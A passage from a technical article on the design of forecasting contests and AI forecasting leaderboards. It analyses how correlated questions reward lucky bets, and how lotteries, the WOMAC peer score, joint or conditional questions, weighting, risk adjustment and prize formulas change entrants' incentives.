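events. With ten entrants, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 106,000. The corresponding guarantee for highest-score-wins needs only about 920, but it assumes that everyone is honest. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behavior costs nothing "up to constant factors," and in this case the constant factor is more than 100.

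I-ELF has the better guarantee when there are few entrants, at about 26,000 events for the same ten entrants. Multiplicative weights needs fewer events than I-ELF once there are around 40 entrants, because its requirement grows only with the logarithm of their number. All these figures are enough even in the worst case, so a typical contest might need far fewer events.

The next table compares the rules over 10,000 flips, with the same three forecasters as before and a learning rate of 0.0025.

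| Rule | Calibrated forecaster wins, independent coins | Calibrated forecaster wins, shared hidden coin |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | More than 99% | Less than 1% |
| ELF | 34% | 34% |
| I-ELF | 92% | 5% |
| Multiplicative weights | 50% | 32% |

Multiplicative weights looks like a reasonable compromise here only because the contest is still short for such a low learning rate. With 100,000 flips, the calibrated forecaster wins more than 99 percent of the time if the coins are independent and less than 1 percent of the time if they share a hidden coin. In a long contest with linked flips, no learning rate gives her more than about a 36 percent chance against these two bettors, because any rate that makes scores matter more also favors the bettor who guessed right.

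### What the guarantee for linked events covers

Frongillo and colleagues later extended the guarantee to events with block correlation, in which at most $b$ events strongly influence any one event and all the others together move its probability by less than $c$. The organizer has to lower the learning rate to $\varepsilon/(80b)$, and $c$ can be at most $\varepsilon/20$. The contest then needs

$$m=\frac{400\,b^2\ln(8n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

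events. With ten entrants and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, that comes to about 267,000 events if $b$ is 1 and 27 million if $b$ is 10. ForecastBench asks 500 questions every two weeks, or about 13,000 a year. At that rate, the first figure would take about 20 years and the second about 2,000.

Even with that many questions, an organizer couldn't rely on the guarantee if one cause affected all of them. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee allows events outside a question's block to move its probability by at most 0.005. In the coin model, the other flips move it by about 1/6, more than thirty times that limit. Allowing a shift that large would require $\varepsilon$ to be above 3, which would make the guarantee useless because two Brier scores can differ by at most 1.

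The guarantee still fails if all the flips are in one block, because $b$ then equals $m$ and the required number of events grows with the square of the number available. Adding questions therefore increases the shortfall.

A gap of 0.1 is also too coarse to distinguish the calibrated forecaster from the two bettors. The bettors' expected Brier scores are only 0.028 worse, so a rule that always picked a bettor would still pick someone within 0.1 of the best. The organizer would need an $\varepsilon$ below 0.028, which would reduce the permitted outside influence to about 0.0014. An election that shifted every question by even one percentage point would exceed that limit.

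The guarantee is useful when a contest has many small groups of linked questions and hardly any connection between the groups. Multiplicative weights can then eventually find a good forecaster without giving anyone much reason to lie.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a rule without a lottery. Their rule, WOMAC ("Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd"), compares each forecast with what the best of the other forecasters said instead of with the outcome.

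For each forecaster and each question, the organizer does the following:

1. Set that forecaster's predictions aside, and use the outcomes of the other questions to find out how best to combine everyone else's predictions.
2. Apply that combination to the question, which gives a reference probability.
3. Take the squared difference between the forecaster's prediction and the reference.

The winner is the forecaster with the smallest total. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a version in which the reference is the average prediction of the most accurate few percent of the other forecasters.

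In one example, an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens anyway. An expert who said 0.06 gets a terrible Brier score of 0.88. If her best peers averaged 0.04, her penalty under WOMAC is only 0.0004.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a WOMAC score predicts later accuracy better than an ordinary Brier score. They used 1,683 people who answered all 50 questions in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, and 304 people and 58 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a US government research program. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions at random, scored everyone on them both ways, and checked how well each score correlated with the Brier score on ten other questions. WOMAC did better on both datasets, though its advantage was smaller on the second. The advantage also shrank as the number of scored questions grew. Averaging roughly the top 5 percent of forecasters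 produced the best reference, but the exact cutoff hardly mattered.

This is decent evidence that WOMAC reduces the effect of luck in individual outcomes. It can't show whether WOMAC reduces the effect of luck from a shared cause, because the questions used for scoring and the ten used for checking came from the same contest.

In the coin model, WOMAC still rewards that luck. Suppose 300 people enter, 100 of each type, and the organizer uses the average forecast of the most accurate 5 percent as the reference. If the flips favor heads, those people are all heads bettors, and the reference is 2/3. The heads bettors match it exactly, while the calibrated forecasters miss it by 1/6 on every flip. With 100 linked flips, a calibrated forecaster wins about 4 percent of the time, the same as when the organizer scores against outcomes.

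Srinivasan and colleagues assume that questions are independent. When they aren't, the paper suggests fitting WOMAC separately to each cluster of related questions. But all the linked flips belong to one cluster, and the best peers within it are still the people who guessed the hidden coin.

WOMAC does protect against a few isolated gamblers. Suppose the field has five heads bettors, five tails bettors and 290 calibrated forecasters, and the flips favor heads. The reference group of 15 contains the five heads bettors and ten calibrated forecasters, so the reference is about 0.56. That is closer to the calibrated forecast of 0.5 than to the heads bettors' 2/3, so a calibrated forecaster wins. Under the highest-score-wins rule, a heads bettor would have won. But the protection fails with nine bettors on each side, even though each side is only 3 percent of the field, because the heads bettors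 then pull the reference closer to their own forecast than to 0.5.

The protection comes from rewarding agreement, which can penalize the best forecaster. Suppose 299 people answer 0.5 to every question, and one expert knows that half of the events have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. She would easily win on the Brier score. Under WOMAC, her reference is 0.5 because it excludes her own forecast, so her penalty is 0.16 per question. Everyone else's reference is the average of her forecast and fourteen answers of 0.5, so their penalties are below 0.001 and she finishes last. If the organizer narrowed the reference group to the single best peer, the others would be compared with her, and she would only tie.

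That is an extreme case. Srinivasan and colleagues have in mind a contest where many entrants have useful information and make separate errors, so the average of the best entrants' forecasts is close to the true probability. They also argue that entrants won't just try to guess what the crowd thinks, because the reference group is made up of entrants who did well against real outcomes. This seems reasonable for a contest with a thousand human entrants, but it is more doubtful for bots that mostly use the same few language models, since averaging doesn't remove errors they share. A bot built on a different model could lose points on the questions where it was right and the others were wrong.

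Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that WOMAC keeps forecasts honest either. Their proof covers an idealized contest in which the organizer knows the true probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, WOMAC is a deterministic rule that uses forecasts and outcomes, so Witkowski and colleagues' theorem applies to it. Honest forecasting therefore cannot be strictly best against every possible set of rivals, though it could still be a good response when the rivals are honest.

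### Why organizers avoid lotteries

In 2025, Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no meaningful competition that had used either ELF or the multiplicative-weights lottery. They say organizers strongly prefer the ordinary rule despite its bad incentives, and that an important reason is the randomness of the two alternatives.

Some organizers of play-money prediction markets have used random draws, including one scheme, mentioned by Witkowski and colleagues, that awarded prizes at random among traders who were high enough on the leaderboard. A trader just below the cutoff still has an incentive to gamble to get above it. Witkowski and colleagues note that drawing a winner with chances proportional to account balances would work better, since traders would then want to maximize their expected balance.

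Monroe and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the organizer drops the low scorers, then runs a multiplicative-weights draw with a higher learning rate among the rest. This would give skilled entrants a better chance than the full lottery does, but it may have the same difficulty. Entrants near the cutoff would again care whether they clear it, and a correct bet on a shared event is a good way to do so.

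Organizers have practical reasons for their reluctance, too. A contest is supposed to show who forecasts best, but under ELF with 100 entrants, the best forecaster will lose at least 98 percent of the time. Entrants would also have to trust the draw, although an organizer could address this by committing in advance to a public source of random numbers.

Duplicate entries are harder to prevent. Submitting a second copy of the same forecasts doesn't help under the highest-score-wins rule, but under ELF each copy adds another chance to win. In a field of 100 similar entrants, someone who secretly added nine copies of their own entry would raise their chance of winning from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Metaculus already limits each user to one bot that can win prizes, but a lottery would make breaking that rule much more profitable.

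For a public leaderboard, Witkowski and colleagues suggest adapting I-ELF to rank entrants by the number of lotteries they win. This preserves the incentives for honest forecasting when events are independent. But with a few hundred questions, the order would be mostly noise, so a second draw from the same forecasts would produce a different leaderboard. Few developers would accept such a rank as a measure of their system, and few customers would care about it.

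Publishing each entrant's chance of winning, instead of the result of a draw, would leave entrants who want to rank first with the same reason to bet on a shared event. Under both ELF and multiplicative weights, the entrant with the best average Brier score always has the highest chance, so sorting by chance produces the ordinary leaderboard. A lottery can keep forecasts honest when entrants care only about the prize it awards, but AI developers also compete for reputation, which they get from the published scores.

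## Questions, scores and prizes that make the bet pay less

Organizers also need remedies that let them keep the public leaderboard. The most direct is to test entrants in several periods, because a lucky guess about one election doesn't help an entrant predict the next event.

### Several periods

Paleka and colleagues recommend this, provided that organizers change both the date from which entrants forecast and the dates on which the questions resolve.

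Suppose a backtest asks systems to forecast from September 2024, first about early 2025 and then about late 2025. The presidential election is undecided in both tests, so a system that correctly guesses the winner does well in both. If the second test starts from September 2025 instead, every system can know who is president, and the earlier guess gives no advantage. Other undecided events now link the questions, and a forecaster that commits to one outcome has to guess again.

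Paleka and colleagues don't calculate how many periods this takes, but we can extend their coin model to find out. Suppose there are K hidden coins, one for each period, and a very large number of flips depend on each. The committed forecaster guesses each hidden coin separately and forecasts 2/3 or 1/3 to match, while the calibrated forecaster always forecasts 1/2. Relative to the calibrated forecaster, the committed forecaster gains 0.057 per flip on the log score when a guess is right and loses 0.174 when it is wrong, so the committed forecaster comes out ahead only if more than 75.5 percent of the guesses are right.

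| Hidden coins | Correct guesses needed | Chance that one guesser beats the calibrated forecaster | Chance that at least one of 100 guessers does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | More than 99.9% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 40 | 31 | 0.03% | 3% |

The last column matters more for a leaderboard. After ten periods, most individual gamblers lose to the calibrated forecaster, but a field of 100 will almost certainly include one who wins, if they guess independently. Systems built on the same language model would probably make fewer distinct guesses. Shorter periods also make a lucky win more likely. With 100 flips per hidden coin, a single gambler's chance of beating the calibrated forecaster is about 6 percent with ten coins and 1.4 percent with twenty.

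Small bets still win much more often than large ones. A forecaster who says 0.51 or 0.49 needs only slightly more than half of the guesses to be right, and with twenty coins beats the calibrated forecaster 41 percent of the time. Organizers can probably accept this, since such forecasts are almost as useful as honest ones.

The main drawback of using many seasons is the time it takes. Metaculus (2026) runs its main bot tournament three times a year, so twenty seasons would take almost seven years, and developers replace their systems much sooner. Twenty rounds of its two-week MiniBench series would take only forty weeks, but all the rounds before an election depend on the same undecided vote. Hidden events in different periods can also be correlated, as when a rising stock market lasts for years. By the design-effect formula, ten periods whose hidden events have a correlation of 0.2 count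 as only 3.6 independent periods.

Backtests avoid the wait, but they work only for periods after a model's training data ends. Paleka and colleagues note that this window is shrinking because developers now train models on data from closer to their release date and replace them faster. New models, which are the ones people want to rank, have hardly any usable test periods compared with old ones.

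Entrants must also be unable to hide their bad periods. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters can choose which contest results to publicize. An entrant who bets on a different hidden coin in each of ten contests has a 99.9 percent chance of guessing at least one correctly, and can advertise only that result.

### Joint forecasts

The calibrated forecaster falls behind a lucky bettor on every flip because she can't show in her answers to separate questions that the flips will probably mostly land the same way. She could if the contest asked for a single joint forecast, with a probability for each complete list of outcomes.

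To make one, she works out how likely each list $x$ is under either value of the hidden coin, then gives each value half the weight:

$$P(x)=\tfrac12 P_{\text{heads}}(x)+\tfrac12 P_{\text{tails}}(x).$$

The heads bettor's joint forecast is $P_{\text{heads}}$ and the tails bettor's is $P_{\text{tails}}$. Her probability for the list that comes true is at least half of the better bettor's, so her log score is at most $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) worse than that bettor's. This limit doesn't depend on the number of flips. The table shows expected total log scores over 100 flips.

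| Forecaster | If the coin favors heads | If the coin favors tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bettor | −63.7 | −86.8 | −75.2 |
| Tails bettor | −86.8 | −63.7 | −75.2 |
| Calibrated, scored flip by flip | −69.3 | −69.3 | −69.3 |
| Calibrated, with a joint forecast | −64.3 | −64.3 | −64.3 |

If each flip is scored separately, the calibrated forecaster trails the lucky bettor by about 5.7 points after 100 flips and 57 after 1,000, but with a joint forecast she trails by 0.69 in both cases.

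She still doesn't finish first. Her probability is the average of the two bettors' probabilities, so it can never be higher than both. But the gap is fixed, so she can easily overcome it with skill. If her knowledge of individual questions gains her 0.01 per flip, she can expect to overtake the lucky bettor after about 70 flips. With separate scoring, she would have to gain more than 0.057 per flip to overtake the lucky bettor, however long the contest was.

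Joint scoring in effect turns all the flips that depend on one hidden coin into a single question about that coin, so it works especially well over several periods. With ten hidden coins and 100 flips for each, a bettor has to guess all ten coins correctly to beat the joint forecaster, which happens about once in 1,024 attempts. Even with 100 such bettors, at least one would win only about 9 percent of the time.

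Nobody could fill in such a forecast by hand, since 100 yes-or-no questions have more than $10^{30}$ possible lists of answers. Asking about pairs of questions is more practical, and ForecastBench originally did this. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that half of the 1,000 questions in each round combined two ordinary questions from the same source. Systems had to give a probability for each of the four combinations of answers.

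The combinations made the benchmark much larger. Each pair of dataset questions required 32 forecasts, four for each of eight dates, and ForecastBench (2025) put the total at about 11,250 forecasts per round. Karger and colleagues didn't ask people to forecast the combinations, because expert forecasters' time was expensive. They estimated those human forecasts by multiplying each person's probabilities for the separate questions, as if the questions were independent.

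Superforecasters did better than the language models even with this handicap. On ordinary questions, their Brier score was 0.096, against 0.122 for the best model. With combinations included, the scores were 0.076 and 0.130. A perfectly informed forecaster also tends to get lower Brier scores on combinations, since most of the four probabilities are small. The models were from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Bastani and colleagues list no combinations in describing the later version.

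Scoring questions in pairs also does little to stop a bet on a cause that many questions share. In the coin model, a bettor who guessed correctly gains 0.113 on two flips scored separately and 0.107 on two flips scored as a pair, and the gains add up from one pair to the next. The 0.69 limit applies only when one joint forecast covers all the questions that depend on the hidden coin.

### Updating and conditional questions

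A contest can get the benefit of a full joint forecast by asking its questions in sequence. The probability of a whole list of outcomes equals the probability of the first outcome, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

$$\ln P(x_1,\ldots,x_N)=\ln P(x_1)+\ln P(x_2\mid x_1)+\cdots+\ln P(x_N\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{N-1}).$$

The right side is the total log score of somebody who forecasts one flip at a time and updates after each result. In the coin model, she starts at 1/2, moves to 5/9 after one head and 3/5 after two, and reaches about 0.66 once heads lead by five. Her total stays within 0.69 of the lucky bettor's. The equality holds only for the log score, but her expected deficit also stops growing under the Brier score, because her forecasts soon match the bettor's.

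Contests differ in whether later updates count toward prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), the organizers took a snapshot of all forecasts on January 17 and used it to rank entrants and divide the $10,000 prize pool. Later updates counted only toward other leaderboards, so entrants could not revise a January bet on the year's big event for the prizes. The Metaculus Cup bases its forecasting prize on time-averaged scores. If an election is settled 30 days into a 100-day question, everyone can switch to the right probability given the result for the other 70 days. The bettor who guessed the result still leads, but by only about 30 percent as much as if no one could update.

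Averaging scores over time can create a new incentive to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen consider a question with a 10 percent chance of resolving yes after two weeks and a 90 percent chance of resolving no after a year. If the organizer averages scores only over the days before the question resolves, the first two weeks determine the whole score if the answer is yes but only a small part of it if the answer is no. Forecasters then maximize their expected score by forecasting 74 percent for those two weeks. The solution, described in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, is to average over the whole scheduled period and count the days after an early resolution as zero.

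When all the linked questions resolve together, nobody can learn from the first few. If the organizer can identify the shared event in advance, they can ask conditional questions instead. In the student loan example, entrants would give one probability to apply if the Republicans win and another if the Democrats win, and the organizer would cancel the question whose condition turned out to be false. The calibrated forecaster would answer 0.8 and 0.3, and other entrants could give the same answers regardless of who they expected to win. Entrants could gain from guessing the election winner only if a separate question asked about it.

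This requires twice as many forecasts, half of which the organizer never scores. With three undecided events, each question would need eight versions. The organizer could seldom test forecasts about unlikely conditions, even though a policymaker may want to check those most.

Organizers also have to know which questions are linked. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) announced a $5,000 contest for mapping links between questions in its spring Cup. Each participant's map would go to a separate bot, and Metaculus would award prizes based on how well these bots did against an otherwise similar bot without links. This rewards people for links that improve forecasts, but a real link can make little difference in one season.

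### Weights

If entrants answer linked questions separately, the organizer can still give each one less weight. Suppose a contest has 100 linked flips and 100 unrelated questions. A calibrated forecaster gains 0.03 points on the lucky bettor per unrelated question, 3 points in all, but loses 5.7 points to the bettor on the flips. If the organizer weights the flips so that together they count as 8.3 questions, their effective number, her loss on them falls to about 0.5 points and she wins the contest.

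Weights don't change the ranking if every question depends on the same coin, because they shrink all the gaps between scores equally. They can also discard useful evidence, since someone who knows a lot about the details of 100 linked questions would get credit for only about eight.

The organizer has to choose the weights before knowing the outcomes. Suppose an entrant believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and expects the organizer to halve the question's weight if the event happens. Her best report is then about 0.54. Metaculus shows unusual weights on the question page.

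An organizer with results from several periods can also report each system's average score separately for each outcome of the shared event. This isn't possible after a single election, which has only one outcome. A system that always bets on heads would score much better in periods when the coin favors heads than in other periods, so its lean would be easy to see. A system that makes a new guess each period would be harder to spot.

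Giving the two averages equal weight when ranking entrants would be a mistake. If the coin has an 80 percent chance of favoring heads, an honest forecast of heads on each flip is 0.6, but equal weights would make 0.5 the best answer.

### Risk-adjusted scores

Paleka and colleagues also suggest borrowing from finance, where investors compare a fund's average return with how much its returns vary. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure, divides the average return above a benchmark by the standard deviation of that excess return. For forecasters, the return could be the improvement in log score over a forecast of 0.5.

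This can't detect a bet on an event that happened only once. When Z = 1, the heads bettor's improvement averages 0.057 per flip, with a standard deviation of 0.33, for a ratio of 0.17. An expert who answers unrelated questions and knows which ones have a probability of 2/3 and which have 1/3 would have improvements with exactly the same distribution. No calculation based only on these improvements could distinguish her skill from the bettor's luck. The main risk in the bet was that the hidden coin would land the other way, which affects the scores only if it happens.

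Over several periods, adjusting scores for risk can help distinguish bettors from steady forecasters. A bettor who guesses eight out of ten coin flips correctly leads by an average of 0.010 per flip, but gains 0.057 on each correct guess and loses 0.174 on each wrong one. A forecaster who leads by 0.010 in every period has the same average but a much better ratio of average lead to variability. With only two periods, however, a bettor has a one-in-four chance of guessing both flips correctly and looking skilled and steady.

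Under a risk-adjusted score, an entrant can copy the benchmark and depart from it only when almost certain, which may give a high score while adding little useful information. The M6 investment contest used a risk-adjusted score, yet a strategy designed to finish first still worked in Staněk's simulations.

### Removing the shared bet

Numerai, a hedge fund that uses stock predictions from outside data scientists, deals with common causes more directly. In its Signals competition, it removes the part of each submission that known factors such as country and industry can explain, and scores the rest. Otherwise, a model that favors one industry could look skilled while that industry is rising.

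A forecasting contest could do something similar:

1. For each question, estimate how much the probability of yes depends on the shared event. In the earlier examples, the difference between a Republican and a Democratic win was 0.50 for student loan collections and 0.88 for leaving the Paris agreement.
2. Take an entrant's forecasts and subtract a reference forecast, such as the market price. If the market is calibrated, an entrant who has committed to a Republican win differs from it by 0.25 on the first question and 0.44 on the second.
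3. Find the multiple of the numbers from step 1 that best fits these differences, and subtract it. Here the multiple is 0.5 and it fits exactly, so nothing remains of the bet and the organizer scores the entrant as if she had submitted the market's forecasts.

If the estimates are right, the election result no longer gives any entrant an advantage in total Brier score, because the adjusted forecasts differ only in ways unrelated to the election. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score, but an entrant who exaggerates the election's effect in proportion to the estimates from step 1 would score the same as if they had been honest.

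This adjustment removes credit for real insight about the election as well as for lucky guesses. An organizer who values that insight can ask about the election separately and count it as one question. The adjustment also requires someone to estimate the effects in step 1, and it doesn't correct for bets on causes that no one noticed.

### Sharing out the prize money

Metaculus doesn't give all its prize money to first place. Its tournaments use the Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between an entrant's log score and the average of everyone else's. Metaculus adds up the weighted Peer scores to get a total $T_i$ for each entrant, sets negative totals to zero for the purpose of prizes, and pays entrant $i$ this share of the pool:

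$$\frac{T_i^2}{\sum_j T_j^2}.$$

Sylvain gives an example with a $1,000 prize pool in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Forecasters with total scores of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48, and two others with negative totals receive nothing.

Metaculus had considered making each forecaster's share of the prize pool proportional to their total score, but Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that this gave the best forecasters too little of the money. In a test on past tournaments, squaring the total scores gave an average of 21 percent of the pool to the top forecaster and 73 percent to the top ten. The previous formula had given 41 percent to the top forecaster, and in some tournaments one person had won more than 90 percent.

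The FAQ correctly calls the current method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, but the independence is crucial. Squaring totals makes large ones disproportionately valuable, so an entrant can gain from a gamble that lowers her average total.

Suppose an entrant expects 500 points from other questions, and her share of the pool is small enough that her own result hardly affects the denominator. She also answers 100 flips on which everyone else says 0.5. The table shows what happens if she moves each forecast 0.05 away from 0.5, either choosing a direction separately for each independent coin or moving all her forecasts in the same direction on linked flips.

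| Her forecasts on the 100 flips | Average total | Average prize, compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 500 | 100% |
| Gambling on independent coins | 450 | 85% |
| Gambling on one hidden coin | 450 | 129% |

A very small bet on independent coins raises her average prize only if she expects fewer than 100 points in total, however many coins there are. On $N$ flips that share a hidden coin, a very small bet raises her average prize if she expects fewer than about $11N+89$ points, so adding linked questions increases the temptation to gamble.

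Entrants in the middle of the field have a stronger incentive to bet than the leaders. In one bot tournament, Metaculus lists a leader with 4,020 points and a prize of $9,658, and another bot with 615 points and $226. By this rule, the second bot would have gained from a small bet on any event that linked 48 questions as closely as the flips, while the leader would have needed an event that linked more than 350.

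The organizer could remove the temptation by making payments change in a straight line with the score. One way is to pay each entrant a share of the pool equal to her chance of winning the ELF lottery. This needs no draw, but it has the same weakness as the lottery, because the best of 100 entrants could never receive more than 2 percent of the pool. Another way is to pay a fixed amount per point, but the organizer can't know the total cost in advance. Sempere and Lawsen mention that drawback for a related scheme and expect funders to dislike it.

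None of these payments affects the value of being ranked first. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, perhaps with larger prizes to make up for the lost reputation. That could work for a contest whose organizer only wants good forecasts, but it would defeat the purpose of an AI leaderboard, which is to show people which systems are best.

### Entry limits and ties

Limits on entries mainly stop people from covering both sides of a bet. Metaculus's general rules allow each person one entry and disqualify anyone who enters more than once. Metaculus says an earlier bot tournament allowed one bot per person or team. The newer limit per user is weaker if several members of a team can each register a bot. Bot makers must also share their code or describe how the bot works, and must let a Metaculus staff member inspect the code. These rules make it harder to hide near-copies.

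Running a contest over several periods also makes extra entries less useful. With ten hidden coins, a team whose two entries make opposite guesses on every coin beats the calibrated forecaster only about 11 percent of the time.

Organizers can also reduce the reward for a lucky bet by declaring ties. Suppose they split the prize equally between the leader and everyone whose average log score per question is within 0.12 of the leader's. In the contest with 100 linked flips, the calibrated forecaster nearly always ties with whichever bettor guessed right, and the other bettor usually falls outside the margin. The calibrated forecaster therefore gets about half the prize nearly every time, while each bettor gets half of it only about half the time, so honest forecasting now pays best.

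The margin can't come from ordinary standard errors, because over a long contest they would make the lucky bettor look like a clear winner.

A margin wide enough to cover the gain from such a bet would also hide many real differences between entrants. It would have to be more than 0.028 on the Brier score, which is over five times the leading AI system's lead over the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. An entrant just outside the margin would also still have a reason to gamble.

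### When one shock affects everything

Most of these remedies assume the organizer can find questions that don't share a cause. Paleka and colleagues doubt this is always possible. They note that organizers could generate far more questions, but an event like the COVID-19 pandemic would probably affect almost all of the ones with any real-world relevance.

During such a shock, cluster weights would make a whole season count as only a few questions. Testing over several periods would still help, but a long pandemic could affect several seasons in a row, which together would count as little more than one season.

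Rare shocks add another problem because, unlike with the hidden coin, the two outcomes aren't equally likely. Suppose a pandemic has a 5 percent chance of starting in any year. A forecaster who ignores this risk will do slightly better than a calibrated one in every quiet year and much worse in a pandemic year. If each year is independent, there is a 60 percent chance of ten quiet years in a row and a 36 percent chance of twenty. The forecaster who ignores the risk would therefore probably come out ahead over ten yearly tests, whereas a committed forecaster would lose about 95 percent of the time over ten fair hidden coins.

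Under joint scoring, a calibrated joint forecast would lose at most 0.05 points on the log score in a quiet year, however many questions a pandemic could have affected, so a small advantage in skill would make up for the loss. Opening questions throughout the season, as Metaculus does, also helps.
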